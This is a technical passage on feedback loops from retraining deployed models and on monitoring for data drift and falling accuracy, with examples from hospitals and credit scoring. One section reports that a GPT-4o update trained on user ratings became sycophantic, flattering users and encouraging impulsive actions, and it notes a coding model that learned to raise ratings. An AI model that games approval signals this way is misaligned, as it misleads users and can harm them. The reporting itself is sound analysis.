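In the general theory, θ stands for all of a model's parameters and z for a data point, meaning one person's inputs and outcome. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. In the ward example, D(θ) contains deteriorations at a rate of 0.30 − εθ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one data point, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

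PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here E means the average over data points drawn from D(θ). Ordinary risk uses a fixed distribution, so changing θ changes only the predictions, whereas in performative risk it also changes the data.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Its parameters θ_PS satisfy

θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

where "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

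θ_PO = arg min_θ PR(θ)

The stable and optimal predictions usually differ. In the ward example with ε = 0.5 and the loss ½(y − θ)², the stable prediction is 20%, with an average loss of 0.080, and the optimal prediction is 27.5%, with an average loss of 0.074. The optimal prediction is badly calibrated, because only about 16% of the patients deteriorate when staff see it, but its loss is lower because a rarer outcome is easier to predict.

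Neither target measures whether patients or borrowers are better off. Suppose a group of borrowers would default at a rate of 10% on standard terms, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point through higher interest. The default rate is then 0.10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted risk. With repeated retraining, the prediction rises from 10% to 15% to 17.5% and settles at 20%. A second group that starts at 12% ends at 24%, so the gap between the groups doubles. The final model is calibrated for both groups, so a calibration check would not reveal that higher interest caused half of the defaults. If each point of predicted risk added 0.9 points, the first group's default rate would settle at 100%, and the model would predict it correctly.

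Stable models are much easier to find and check than optimal ones. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether the parameters change. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm a model is optimal, the developer has to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that it would produce.

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse an experimental search for the optimum. The developer makes two slightly different versions of the model, deploys each to half of the population, and moves the parameters towards the version with the lower loss. In medicine, this would mean repeatedly using randomly altered versions of the model on patients, which a hospital or regulator might not accept.

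### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

ε < μ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they cause differ by at most εd. The difference between distributions is their Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the ward patients, this is the difference between the two deterioration rates.

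The other two symbols, μ and β, bound changes in the slope of the loss function with respect to θ. The slope changes by at least μ when θ moves by one unit, so a large μ means the loss has a sharply defined minimum. The slope changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit, so a large β means the training result depends heavily on the data.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they cause differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least μ per unit of θ, the two retrained models are at most βεd/μ apart. If βε/μ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together, and all starting points lead to the same stable model.

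With the loss ½(y − θ)², the slope is θ − y, so μ and β are both 1 and the condition becomes ε < 1. This is why retraining settles at ε = 0.5 and cycles at ε = 1.2. At ε = 0.5, the distance from the stable prediction halves each round, from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5.

A developer can calculate μ and β for simple models but will rarely know ε, which depends on how staff and treatments respond. Neural networks usually lack the single, sharply curved minimum that the proof requires. If crossing a 25% alert threshold suddenly changes what staff do, a tiny change in θ can cause a large change in the data, and no finite ε bounds that change. Even when the condition holds, the stable model may not be a good one.

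### When outside change is mixed in

Perdomo and colleagues assumed that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic add outside change by making the data in round t a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t is its share of the data, between 0 and 1. At α_t = 0 this is the original theory, and at α_t = 1 it is ordinary drift. The condition for retraining becomes

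ε < μ/((1 − α_min)β)

where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round. The outside data weaken the loop, so retraining can cope with stronger effects.

In the unstable case, ε = 1.2, half of the training records might come from wards that do not use the model, where 30% of similar patients deteriorate. Successive rounds of retraining would then give predictions of 30%, 15%, 21% and 17.4%, eventually settling at 18.75%. Drawing just over one-sixth of the records from those wards would be enough to stop the cycling. But the 18.75% prediction fits neither group, because 30% of patients deteriorate on the wards without the model and only 7.5% on the wards with it.

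If outside causes keep changing the data, the stable model changes too, and retraining always lags behind because it uses data from the previous round. Lee and Zrnic compare the loss of the retrained model with that of the stable model in each round. They prove that the total excess loss is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model has moved. Retraining therefore works well when outside change is slow, but may do badly when the data change sharply between rounds.

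A test of this theory used a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. Simulated applicants adjusted the features they could change, which excluded ones such as age, to improve their scores. The rest of the data came from people who did not respond to the model. When the features of this second group stayed the same, retraining did best if the group made up a large share of the data for a long time. When its features changed at random in every round, retraining did best if its share shrank quickly. The test supports the theory but is weak evidence about real borrowers, because a formula determined how the applicants behaved.

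A monitor who sees only the mixed records cannot tell whether a fall in the deterioration rate means that patients are healthier or that the alerts are working. Retraining treats both cases the same way.

### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what a model still knows about the world after many rounds. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a person with inputs x is

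s(x) + b·h(x)

where h(x) is the deployed model's prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The ward patients have s = 0.30 and b = −0.5. If b lies between −1 and 1, retraining with squared loss settles at s(x)/(1 − b).

All predictions are therefore multiplied by the same factor. For patients with untreated risks of 30% and 15%, the predictions settle at 20% and 10%. The order is right, but both numbers underestimate untreated risk. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking according to the stable signal, but not the absolute values. A hospital that always reviews its ten highest-risk patients would lose little, whereas one with a fixed threshold of 25% would miss the patients whose untreated risk is 30%.

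The ranking stays the same only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Suppose one patient has an untreated risk of 30% from a treatable infection, with b = −0.5, and another has a risk of 24% from a condition that early treatment does not help, with b = 0. Retraining settles at 20% for the first patient and 24% for the second, so the patient who would benefit from an alert now ranks lower. Hardt's more general equations allow for this case, and it seems likely in medicine, where some conditions respond to treatment far better than others.

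When feedback is too strong for retraining to settle, a developer can add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. This technique, regularisation, normally prevents a model from fitting noise, but here it dampens the loop, so retraining settles as long as b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the cycling example, a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the prediction settle at about 11%. The observed rate is then about 17%, so the predictions no longer cycle but are consistently too low. The developer can correct this underestimate only by knowing the feedback strength.

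Hardt also shows how to calculate that strength from three successive versions. The first three predictions in the ward example were 0.30, 0.15 and 0.225. Dividing the second change, 0.075, by the first, −0.15, gives b = −0.5. The stable signal is then 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30, which is the untreated risk that the hospital could no longer observe.

The calculation needs a large amount of data, and it assumes that nothing except the model changes between versions. If the untreated risk had fallen to 27% before the third version, that version would have predicted 0.195. The calculation would then give b = −0.3 and an untreated risk of 24%, which was never the true figure. Hardt notes this limit, which matters in hospitals because treatments and patients often change between versions.

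A ranking can converge towards quality despite very strong positive feedback. Hardt gives the example of a platform where an item's displayed rank accounts for 90% of a click and its quality for 10%. If the platform rescales its scores to a fixed overall size after every round, the ranking's error shrinks by about a tenth per round, so removing 90% of it takes about 22 rounds. But the proof assumes that every kind of item stays in the data, so it doesn't cover a bank that has stopped lending to a group altogether.

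The same mathematics describes language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If 90% of each new training set is generated by models and 10% comes from the original human source, the model's error shrinks by a tenth each round and halves after about seven. If the developer instead keeps all the old generated text and adds new material in the same proportions, progress is far slower, and halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. With no human text at all, Hardt's idealised model does not change, so its errors remain. Earlier research that Hardt cites found that real models can then get worse, for example by losing rare kinds of text.

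### A simulation on 130,000 patients

Vaid and colleagues simulated the loop using intensive-care records of 130,000 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. In their main experiment, they divided the records into ten equal periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. To simulate its use in the second, they changed the outcome to survival for 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if an alert had saved them. They then retrained the model with the altered records, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

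After one retraining on the Boston data, the AUROC was 0.74 and specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.82 and 0.44 for a model that had not affected any patients. False alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the ward example. Shuffling the patients' admission dates made little difference, so ordinary change over time probably did not cause the decline.

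Saved patients may not explain the whole fall, however. The experiment also relabeled as deaths 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted to survive, to represent neglect of people with low scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of them. Saving 5% of those 90 changes four or five records. At a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly clears 396 survivors, and neglect changes about four of those records. These new deaths have low scores, so the threshold must drop far to catch 90% of all deaths, which produces many false alarms.

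The results at higher rates fit this explanation. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, and only slightly further, to 0.41, when they saved 50%. The neglect rate stayed at 1% throughout. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining was harmful even with no or minimal neglect, but their main figures do not separate the two effects. Some of the fall may also come from the altered labels rather than the model, since *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* found that preventing outcomes lowers the measured AUROC of an unchanged model.

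In the 2023 journal version, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The preprint's headline result, a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, is a loss of 38.6%, at the severe end of that range. A 9% loss from the same starting point would have left specificity at 0.40.

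Two other experiments tested how models affect each other. In one, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose alerts could prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct alerts prevented the injury, the simulation changed 185 of those deaths to survivals. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The journal version and the preprint both report a loss of 8% to 15% for this experiment.

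In the other experiment, doctors used a kidney model and a mortality model at the same time. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date. This had little effect when doctors acted on 10% of correct alerts. When they acted on 75%, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death.

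Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies when retraining. One gave the model an extra input that recorded whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction, and the other removed patients from the training data if staff had done so. Both mostly restored the balance between sensitivity and positive predictive value, but neither restored specificity. Models relied too heavily on the extra input and did worse on later patients. Removing patients made deaths even rarer in the training data. For the new mortality model, the remedies made no noticeable difference when the kidney model had prevented many injuries.

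Both remedies also require a record of which predictions staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking patients affected by predictions. Without such records, a hospital might have to exclude every patient the model flagged.

The study is a simulation, so it cannot show how often this happens in real hospitals. The researchers chose the share of patients saved and changed only the recorded outcomes, whereas real treatment also changes later blood tests and vital signs. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that they concluded no single way of updating maintained performance in every case. According to ACP Internist, the researchers advise simulating the updating strategy separately at each hospital before using a model there.

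### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots can have a faster loop, because users rate the answers and developers train on the ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

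OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

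Testing before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the sycophancy and that testers had no explicit instructions to look for it, though some felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI launched the new version because users rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. Those tests were poorly suited to catching the fault because they measured approval, which the training had also rewarded.

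Cursor's Composer produced broken commands for a similar reason. In both cases the ratings were genuine, but the model learned to raise them without becoming more useful. The GPT-4o case involved a single update, so it doesn't show what happens over many rounds, and the explanation of its cause comes from OpenAI itself. The company planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Flattery may raise long-term satisfaction less easily than it earns a thumbs-up, but the people judging would still have been influenced by the model.

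## Detecting shifts in inputs and outputs

Labels are often late or missing, so developers use changes in the inputs and predictions as proxies for changes in performance, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 publications.

Dolin and colleagues test for a data shift separately from performance. The shift test's null hypothesis is that the old and new data have the same distribution. In practice, no two periods have exactly the same mix of patients, so with enough data the test will detect even a trivial difference. The performance test flags only losses larger than its tolerance.

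### Choosing a reference, a window and an alarm

Monitoring without labels compares a recent sample with a reference sample, such as the data used to validate the model. A fixed reference reveals slow change, but one taken in summer may cause alarms every winter. A reference that moves forward in time can miss gradual drift. If the share of patients over 65 rises by half a percentage point a month, from 40% to 55%, a hospital that compares each month with the one two months earlier will never see a difference of more than one point.

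A longer window contains more patients, so it gives steadier figures but delays detection. Subasri and colleagues used a 14-day window in their study of Toronto hospitals, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used samples of 500 chest X-rays from 30-day periods. When the pandemic reduced the number of scans, the researchers lengthened the window until they had enough images. A hospital that did the same would detect changes more slowly when conditions were changing fastest.

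The alarm threshold determines how often false alarms occur. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Anytime-valid tests avoid this buildup because their limit on the chance of a false alarm holds however often the hospital checks the data.

Control charts track a single figure over time. Suppose 100 patients arrive each day and 40% are normally over 65. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when one day's share is more than three standard deviations from the normal level, here below about 25% or above about 55%. If the true share rises to 45%, the first alarm takes more than a month on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of each day's excess over the normal level, minus a small allowance, resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. With an allowance of 2.5 points and an alarm at 20 points, it detects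 the same change in eight or nine days on average.

### Four ways to compare two periods

Suppose the share of patients over 65 is 40% in the reference period and 55% in the current one.

**The population stability index (PSI)**, long used in credit scoring, divides people into groups and compares each group's share p in the reference period with its share q in the current period:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

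The older group contributes 0.15 × ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.048 and the younger group contributes 0.043, so the index is 0.091. Analysts customarily treat values below 0.1 as stable.

**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** avoids grouping. For every age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the two periods, and its statistic D is the largest gap. At age 65 the shares are 60% and 45%, so D is at least 0.15. With n₀ and n₁ patients in the two periods, the alarm level for a 5% false-alarm rate is

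1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁))

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two patients are. If the periods have the same distribution, two patients from different periods are on average as similar as two from the same period. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference period) + (average similarity within the current period) − 2 × (average similarity between periods)

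The simplest kernel for this example scores a pair of patients 1 if they are in the same age group and 0 otherwise. The three averages are then 0.52, 0.505 and 0.49, so MMD² is 0.045 and MMD is 0.212. Kernels for real data usually give graded scores based on the distance between two patients' readings.

A **classifier two-sample test** trains a second model to tell old records from new ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains that an AUROC near 0.5 suggests no shift, while a high AUROC means the periods are easy to separate. The hospital must test the classifier on records it did not train on, because a flexible model can memorise its training records. In the example, the best rule is to guess "new" for anyone over 65 and "old" for everyone else, which is right 57.5% of the time if the two periods contribute equal numbers of records.

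The table compares these results with their alarm levels. The classifier is trained on half of the patients and tested on the other half. The MMD alarm level comes from a general formula in Dolin and colleagues' article.

| Measure | Result | Alarm level with 10,000 patients per period | Alarm level with 100 patients per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KS statistic | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.192 |
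| MMD | 0.212 | 0.049 | 0.488 |
| Classifier accuracy | 57.5% | 50.8% | 58.2% |

The general formula for MMD is conservative. Analysts using it would need about 530 patients per period to detect this shift, compared with about 165 for the KS test. They therefore often use a permutation test instead, which Dolin and colleagues recommend for turning any measure of distance into a statistical test. The analyst pools the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

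### Statistical and practical significance

With 10,000 patients per period, the 15-point rise is about 21 standard errors, so chance could not plausibly explain it. The stability index still does not trigger an alarm, because it measures the size of a change regardless of the number of patients.

The customary alarm level of 0.1 for the population stability index is too low for small samples. With ten equally common groups and 100 patients per period, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.18. A small clinic using the 0.1 level would get frequent alarms even when nothing had shifted.

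Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance. With 10,000 patients per period, a rise from 40% to 41.4% is significant at the 5% level, although few hospitals would need to act on it.

If the model's error rates within each age group stay the same, the age shift changes the overall error rate by 0.15 times the gap between them. With errors of 5% among younger patients and 10% among older ones, the overall rate rises from 7% to 7.75%. A 20-point gap would raise it by 3 points, and with no gap it would not change. A hospital can estimate these effects in advance from the validation results and use them to set its alarm.

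### Many inputs at once

The stability index and the KS test check one input at a time, but the mortality model in the Toronto study had 91 inputs. A hospital that tested 91 unchanged inputs at the 5% level would get four or five false alarms per round on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but the KS test then needs about 2.2 times as many patients to detect the same shift.

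Testing inputs separately also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose a fast pulse and low blood pressure each occur in 20% of patients. If they are unrelated, 4% of patients have both, but if they start to occur only together, 20% do. The distribution of each input is unchanged, yet a patient with both signs may be much sicker than a patient with one. The stability index could compare combinations of inputs, but ten groups for each of 20 inputs would give 10²⁰ combinations, nearly all of them empty.

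MMD compares all the inputs together, so it can detect such a change, but each unchanged input adds noise. A simple version of MMD puts all inputs on the same scale and adds up the squared differences between the two periods' averages. For the age example alone, about 60 patients per period are enough for the expected total to reach the 5% alarm level. With 99 unchanged and unrelated inputs added, it takes about 540 patients per period, and with 999 it takes about 1,700. MMD also depends on the kernel, which may give little weight to the differences that matter. Dolin and colleagues regard the choice of test for high-dimensional data as an open problem.

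A classifier trained to tell records from different periods apart can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, but only with enough data. If it fails to separate the periods, nothing may have changed, or it may have had too few records to learn from.

### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

The model's own outputs are another way to reduce many inputs to a few numbers. They can also reveal label shift. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence of the outcome, the share of patients who set off an alert is

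a = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (a − f)/(s − f)

If a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, an alert rate of 17% implies a prevalence of (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 10%. If alerts rise to 24%, the implied prevalence is 20%. Dolin and colleagues describe a general form of this method, black box shift estimation, which uses unlabelled data and a table of the model's past errors.

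With 10,000 patients, random variation in the alert rate gives the estimated prevalence a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. The bigger risk is that the sensitivity (s) or false-positive rate (f) has changed. If prevalence stayed at 10% and the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 17.8%, the alert rate would also be 24%.

The method is less reliable when outcomes are rare. At the eCART threshold described earlier, about 1.1% of scores precede a deterioration and the false-positive rate is 2.8%. If the false-positive rate rose by just over half a percentage point, deteriorations would appear to have doubled.

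If the estimate is right, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, every patient's odds of the outcome are multiplied by 2.25, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on AI for finding early oesophageal cancer, cites research showing that a change in prevalence also affects how to choose a decision threshold and assess performance.

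Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which can cause confusion because predictions can change while the frequency of true outcomes stays the same.

### Why these methods miss concept drift

Suppose a new treatment halves patients' risk, whatever their readings, while the mix of patients stays the same. A locked model receives the same inputs and produces the same scores, so it still flags 17% of patients, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 24%. The prevalence formula still gives 10%, although the true prevalence is now 5%.

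Comparing inputs or scores cannot detect this change, however many patients are included, because neither distribution has changed. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift requires labels. It first checks whether outcomes have become more or less common. If they have not, it compares the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the two periods. If outcome frequencies have changed, the hospital can compare the inputs separately among patients with and without the outcome, provided there are enough labelled patients in each group.

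This is a problem for their proposed order of work, in which a significant data shift triggers the performance test. If the hospital has no labels when it checks for data shift, pure concept drift will never trigger the performance test. Checking some outcomes on a fixed schedule would close this gap. Many real events also change the inputs, so the hospital may detect them anyway, but it can't rely on that.

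### Experiments on X-rays, eye scans and hospital records

Kore and colleagues tested three drift detectors that need no labels on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings. One detector used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare numerical summaries of the images, another compared the classifier's outputs, and the third combined the two.

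The classifier's average AUROC remained fairly stable when Covid-19 arrived. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of data drift. But the result also means that a shift obvious to radiologists did little measurable harm to the model's overall ranking of cases. The evidence for stable performance is limited because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them.

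They also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined detector to detect a shift, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30%. The groups' starting shares explain part of the difference, since the first change nearly doubles the share of young patients, from 6% to about 11%, while the second raises the share of older patients from 62% to 73%. They cannot explain all of it, because shifts towards inpatients, who made up 57% of the population, were easier to detect than shifts towards outpatients, who made up 19%.

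A direct count of recorded ages would have been far more sensitive, because a rise from 62% to 73% is about 11 standard errors in samples of 4,000. Hospitals that record age, sex and scanner type can therefore monitor them directly and use image-based tests for changes the records don't show.

Sample size also mattered. With 500 images, the detector never found an increase in male patients, even at the largest shift tested. With 4,000 images, it detected the increase once 40% of the sample had been replaced. A small provider might need months to collect that many X-rays.

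*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three detection methods on 130,486 retinal images. The model for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 54% for white patients and 79% for Indian patients, so a change in the mix of patients could alter its overall performance. The classifier test did best, and with 500 training and 500 test images from each period, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye conditions.

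A shift in the sex ratio was much harder to detect. When the share of women rose from 60% to 100%, only the classifier test worked, and it needed 30,000 training images to detect the change 79% of the time. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, but a hospital with patient records would notice the change within a few dozen patients.

Subasri and colleagues found that MMD applied to the model's outputs worked best on artificial shifts in hospital records. On real events, it detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin blood test, which detects heart damage. It did detect shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A detector that uses only outputs can register a new blood test only if the test changes the model's predictions, so the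 model may have depended little on troponin.

The result also depended on the window. The detector found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but with a 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

### Shifts that leave predictions unchanged

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether alarms correspond to harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation, and ran them through two public classifiers. Two monitors applied MMD to samples of 200 images. One used the classifiers' internal representation of each image, reduced from 1,024 numbers to 64, and the other used five of the classifiers' outputs. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%.

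They then constructed a shift that could do no harm. A classifier's last layer calculates its outputs as

z = Wh + b

where h is the internal representation, W is a table of weights and b is a set of constants. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to h leaves every output the same. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests of this kind, and the output monitor in none. The first monitor was right that the data had changed, but an alarm would have sent staff looking for a fault that did not exist in the predictions.

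The representation monitor also missed one kind of shift, raising no alarms when Badea and colleagues altered only the part of the representation that the reduction to 64 numbers had discarded.

The best predictor of harm depended on the measure of harm. The change in the average predicted probabilities best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Its average error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a baseline that always predicted the average increase. The representation signals did no better than the baseline. For a fall in AUROC, however, the representation monitor's MMD gave the best predictions, and the change in average probabilities did worse than the baseline. Some shifts improved calibration, which happened in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and image change.

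These rankings may not hold in hospitals. The image changes were artificial, and both classifiers had AUROCs below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. The finding about harmless shifts is firmer, because it follows from the algebra and because two better classifiers gave the same result.

Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring representations, outputs and delayed labels separately, and matching the response to the evidence. If only the representation changed, staff would check scanners and image processing. They would withdraw the model only with evidence from its outputs or labels. Other systems merge these signals. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the tool CheXstray combines scan metadata, predicted probabilities and image representations into one drift score. A single score is easier to follow on a dashboard, but staff would still have to break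 it down to decide what to do.

### Monitoring at Mayo Clinic

Routine monitoring can also reveal simpler faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed. Most of them outline organs or process images, and together the 17 run more than 10,000 times a week.

Automated daily checks alert IT staff to technical failures and high memory use. Each week, the team reviews usage, failures and data drift with control charts, KS tests and other comparisons. The limits for usage come from earlier years, and those for patient characteristics and scanner settings come from the development data. A new scanner model or a value outside the previous range sets off an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in more depth and asks its users for feedback.

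Two of the clearest warnings came from weekly run counts that fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm that maps nerve pathways. In the other, an infrastructure change had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate, and Mayo retired that algorithm because an alternative was already in use. In either case, a drift test on the algorithm's inputs would have had no new data to compare.

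Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from new photon-counting CT scanners. Individual failure reports showed no clear pattern, but the annual review traced the problem to large images and thin slices, which the scanners often produced. The algorithm ran for over an hour on some of these images before failing, and specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch. The median turnaround was 44 minutes without the algorithm's help and 19 minutes with it.

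Mayo stopped sending the algorithm any images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a replacement. The new rule reduced the failures, but the algorithm's inputs no longer represent all the scans doctors might want to use it on. A monitor that checks only those inputs could show stable data while the algorithm serves a shrinking share of patients.

Cook and colleagues do not report how accurate the algorithms remained over time, so their account is better evidence about operational faults than about gradual loss of accuracy. Mayo does keep specialist-corrected outlines for three algorithms. The annual reviews compare these with the algorithms' own outlines and check whether agreement varies with scanner settings.

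## Tracking the error of a changing model

Changes in a model's inputs and predictions are only indirect evidence about its accuracy. A hospital that has labels can track the error rate directly, but each time new labels arrive, it has to decide whether a rise is real or due to chance.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Suppose a hospital tests once a month whether the error rate has risen, using new patients each time and a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the chance that 24 independent tests all raise no alarm is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. The hospital therefore has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

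Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month's batch, does not solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated sequences of yes/no outcomes and calculated a standard lower confidence limit for the true rate. The limit should be too high only 10% of the time, and it met that standard when they checked each sequence once. When they recalculated it as each sequence grew to 1,000 outcomes, the limit had soon been too high at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

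A hospital that plans exactly 24 tests can run each at about 0.2%, but monitoring usually has no end date. It can instead give the t-th test a false-alarm rate of

α_t = 6α/(π²t²)

These rates never add up to more than α, however many tests the hospital runs, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If α is 5%, the rate is 3% for the first test, 0.76% for the second and 0.005% for the 24th.

Control charts handle repeated checks differently. In a CUSUM chart for an error rate that is normally 10%, with an allowance of 2.5 percentage points, each error adds 0.875 to the running total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.125. With an alarm level of 10, the chart takes about 320 labels on average to detect a rise to 15%, and it raises a false alarm about once every 12,000 labels while the rate stays at 10%. The chart is efficient, but the hospital must know the normal error rate, and there will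 eventually be a false alarm even if the model never gets worse.

### Confidence sequences and the alarm rule

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of observations, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. A hospital that uses one can check the results after every patient and act at any point.

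Podkopaev and Ramdas built an alarm from these intervals. It compares R₀, the model's risk on the original population, with R̄_t, its average risk over the first t cases in use. The hospital first chooses a tolerated rise, ε_tol. It then uses labelled test data to calculate an upper bound U on R₀, which has a probability of at most δ_S of being too low. As labels arrive, it recalculates a lower bound L_t on R̄_t, and the probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ_T. The alarm goes off when

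L_t > U + ε_tol

If the average risk in use never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This is because a false alarm can happen only if U is too low or some L_t is too high, and the chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of the two probabilities.

The rule works for any kind of shift, sudden or gradual, including concept drift. It requires a loss with known limits, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. The money a bank loses on a loan would qualify only if the bank set a maximum. The test data must also be a random sample from the original population, and the cases must be independent. Independence is doubtful on a ward where the model scores the same patient every few hours, so the hospital should probably count each patient once.

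The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed declines in accuracy. If there is no alarm, the model may still be accurate, or the hospital may have too few labels to detect a decline.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. They tried blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them and moving them within the image. The test consistently raised an alarm only for the moved digits, although people would probably find those images the easiest to read.

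### How many labels it takes

The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Spread over all times, it gives

L_t = (observed error rate) − √(ln(1/α_t)/(2t))

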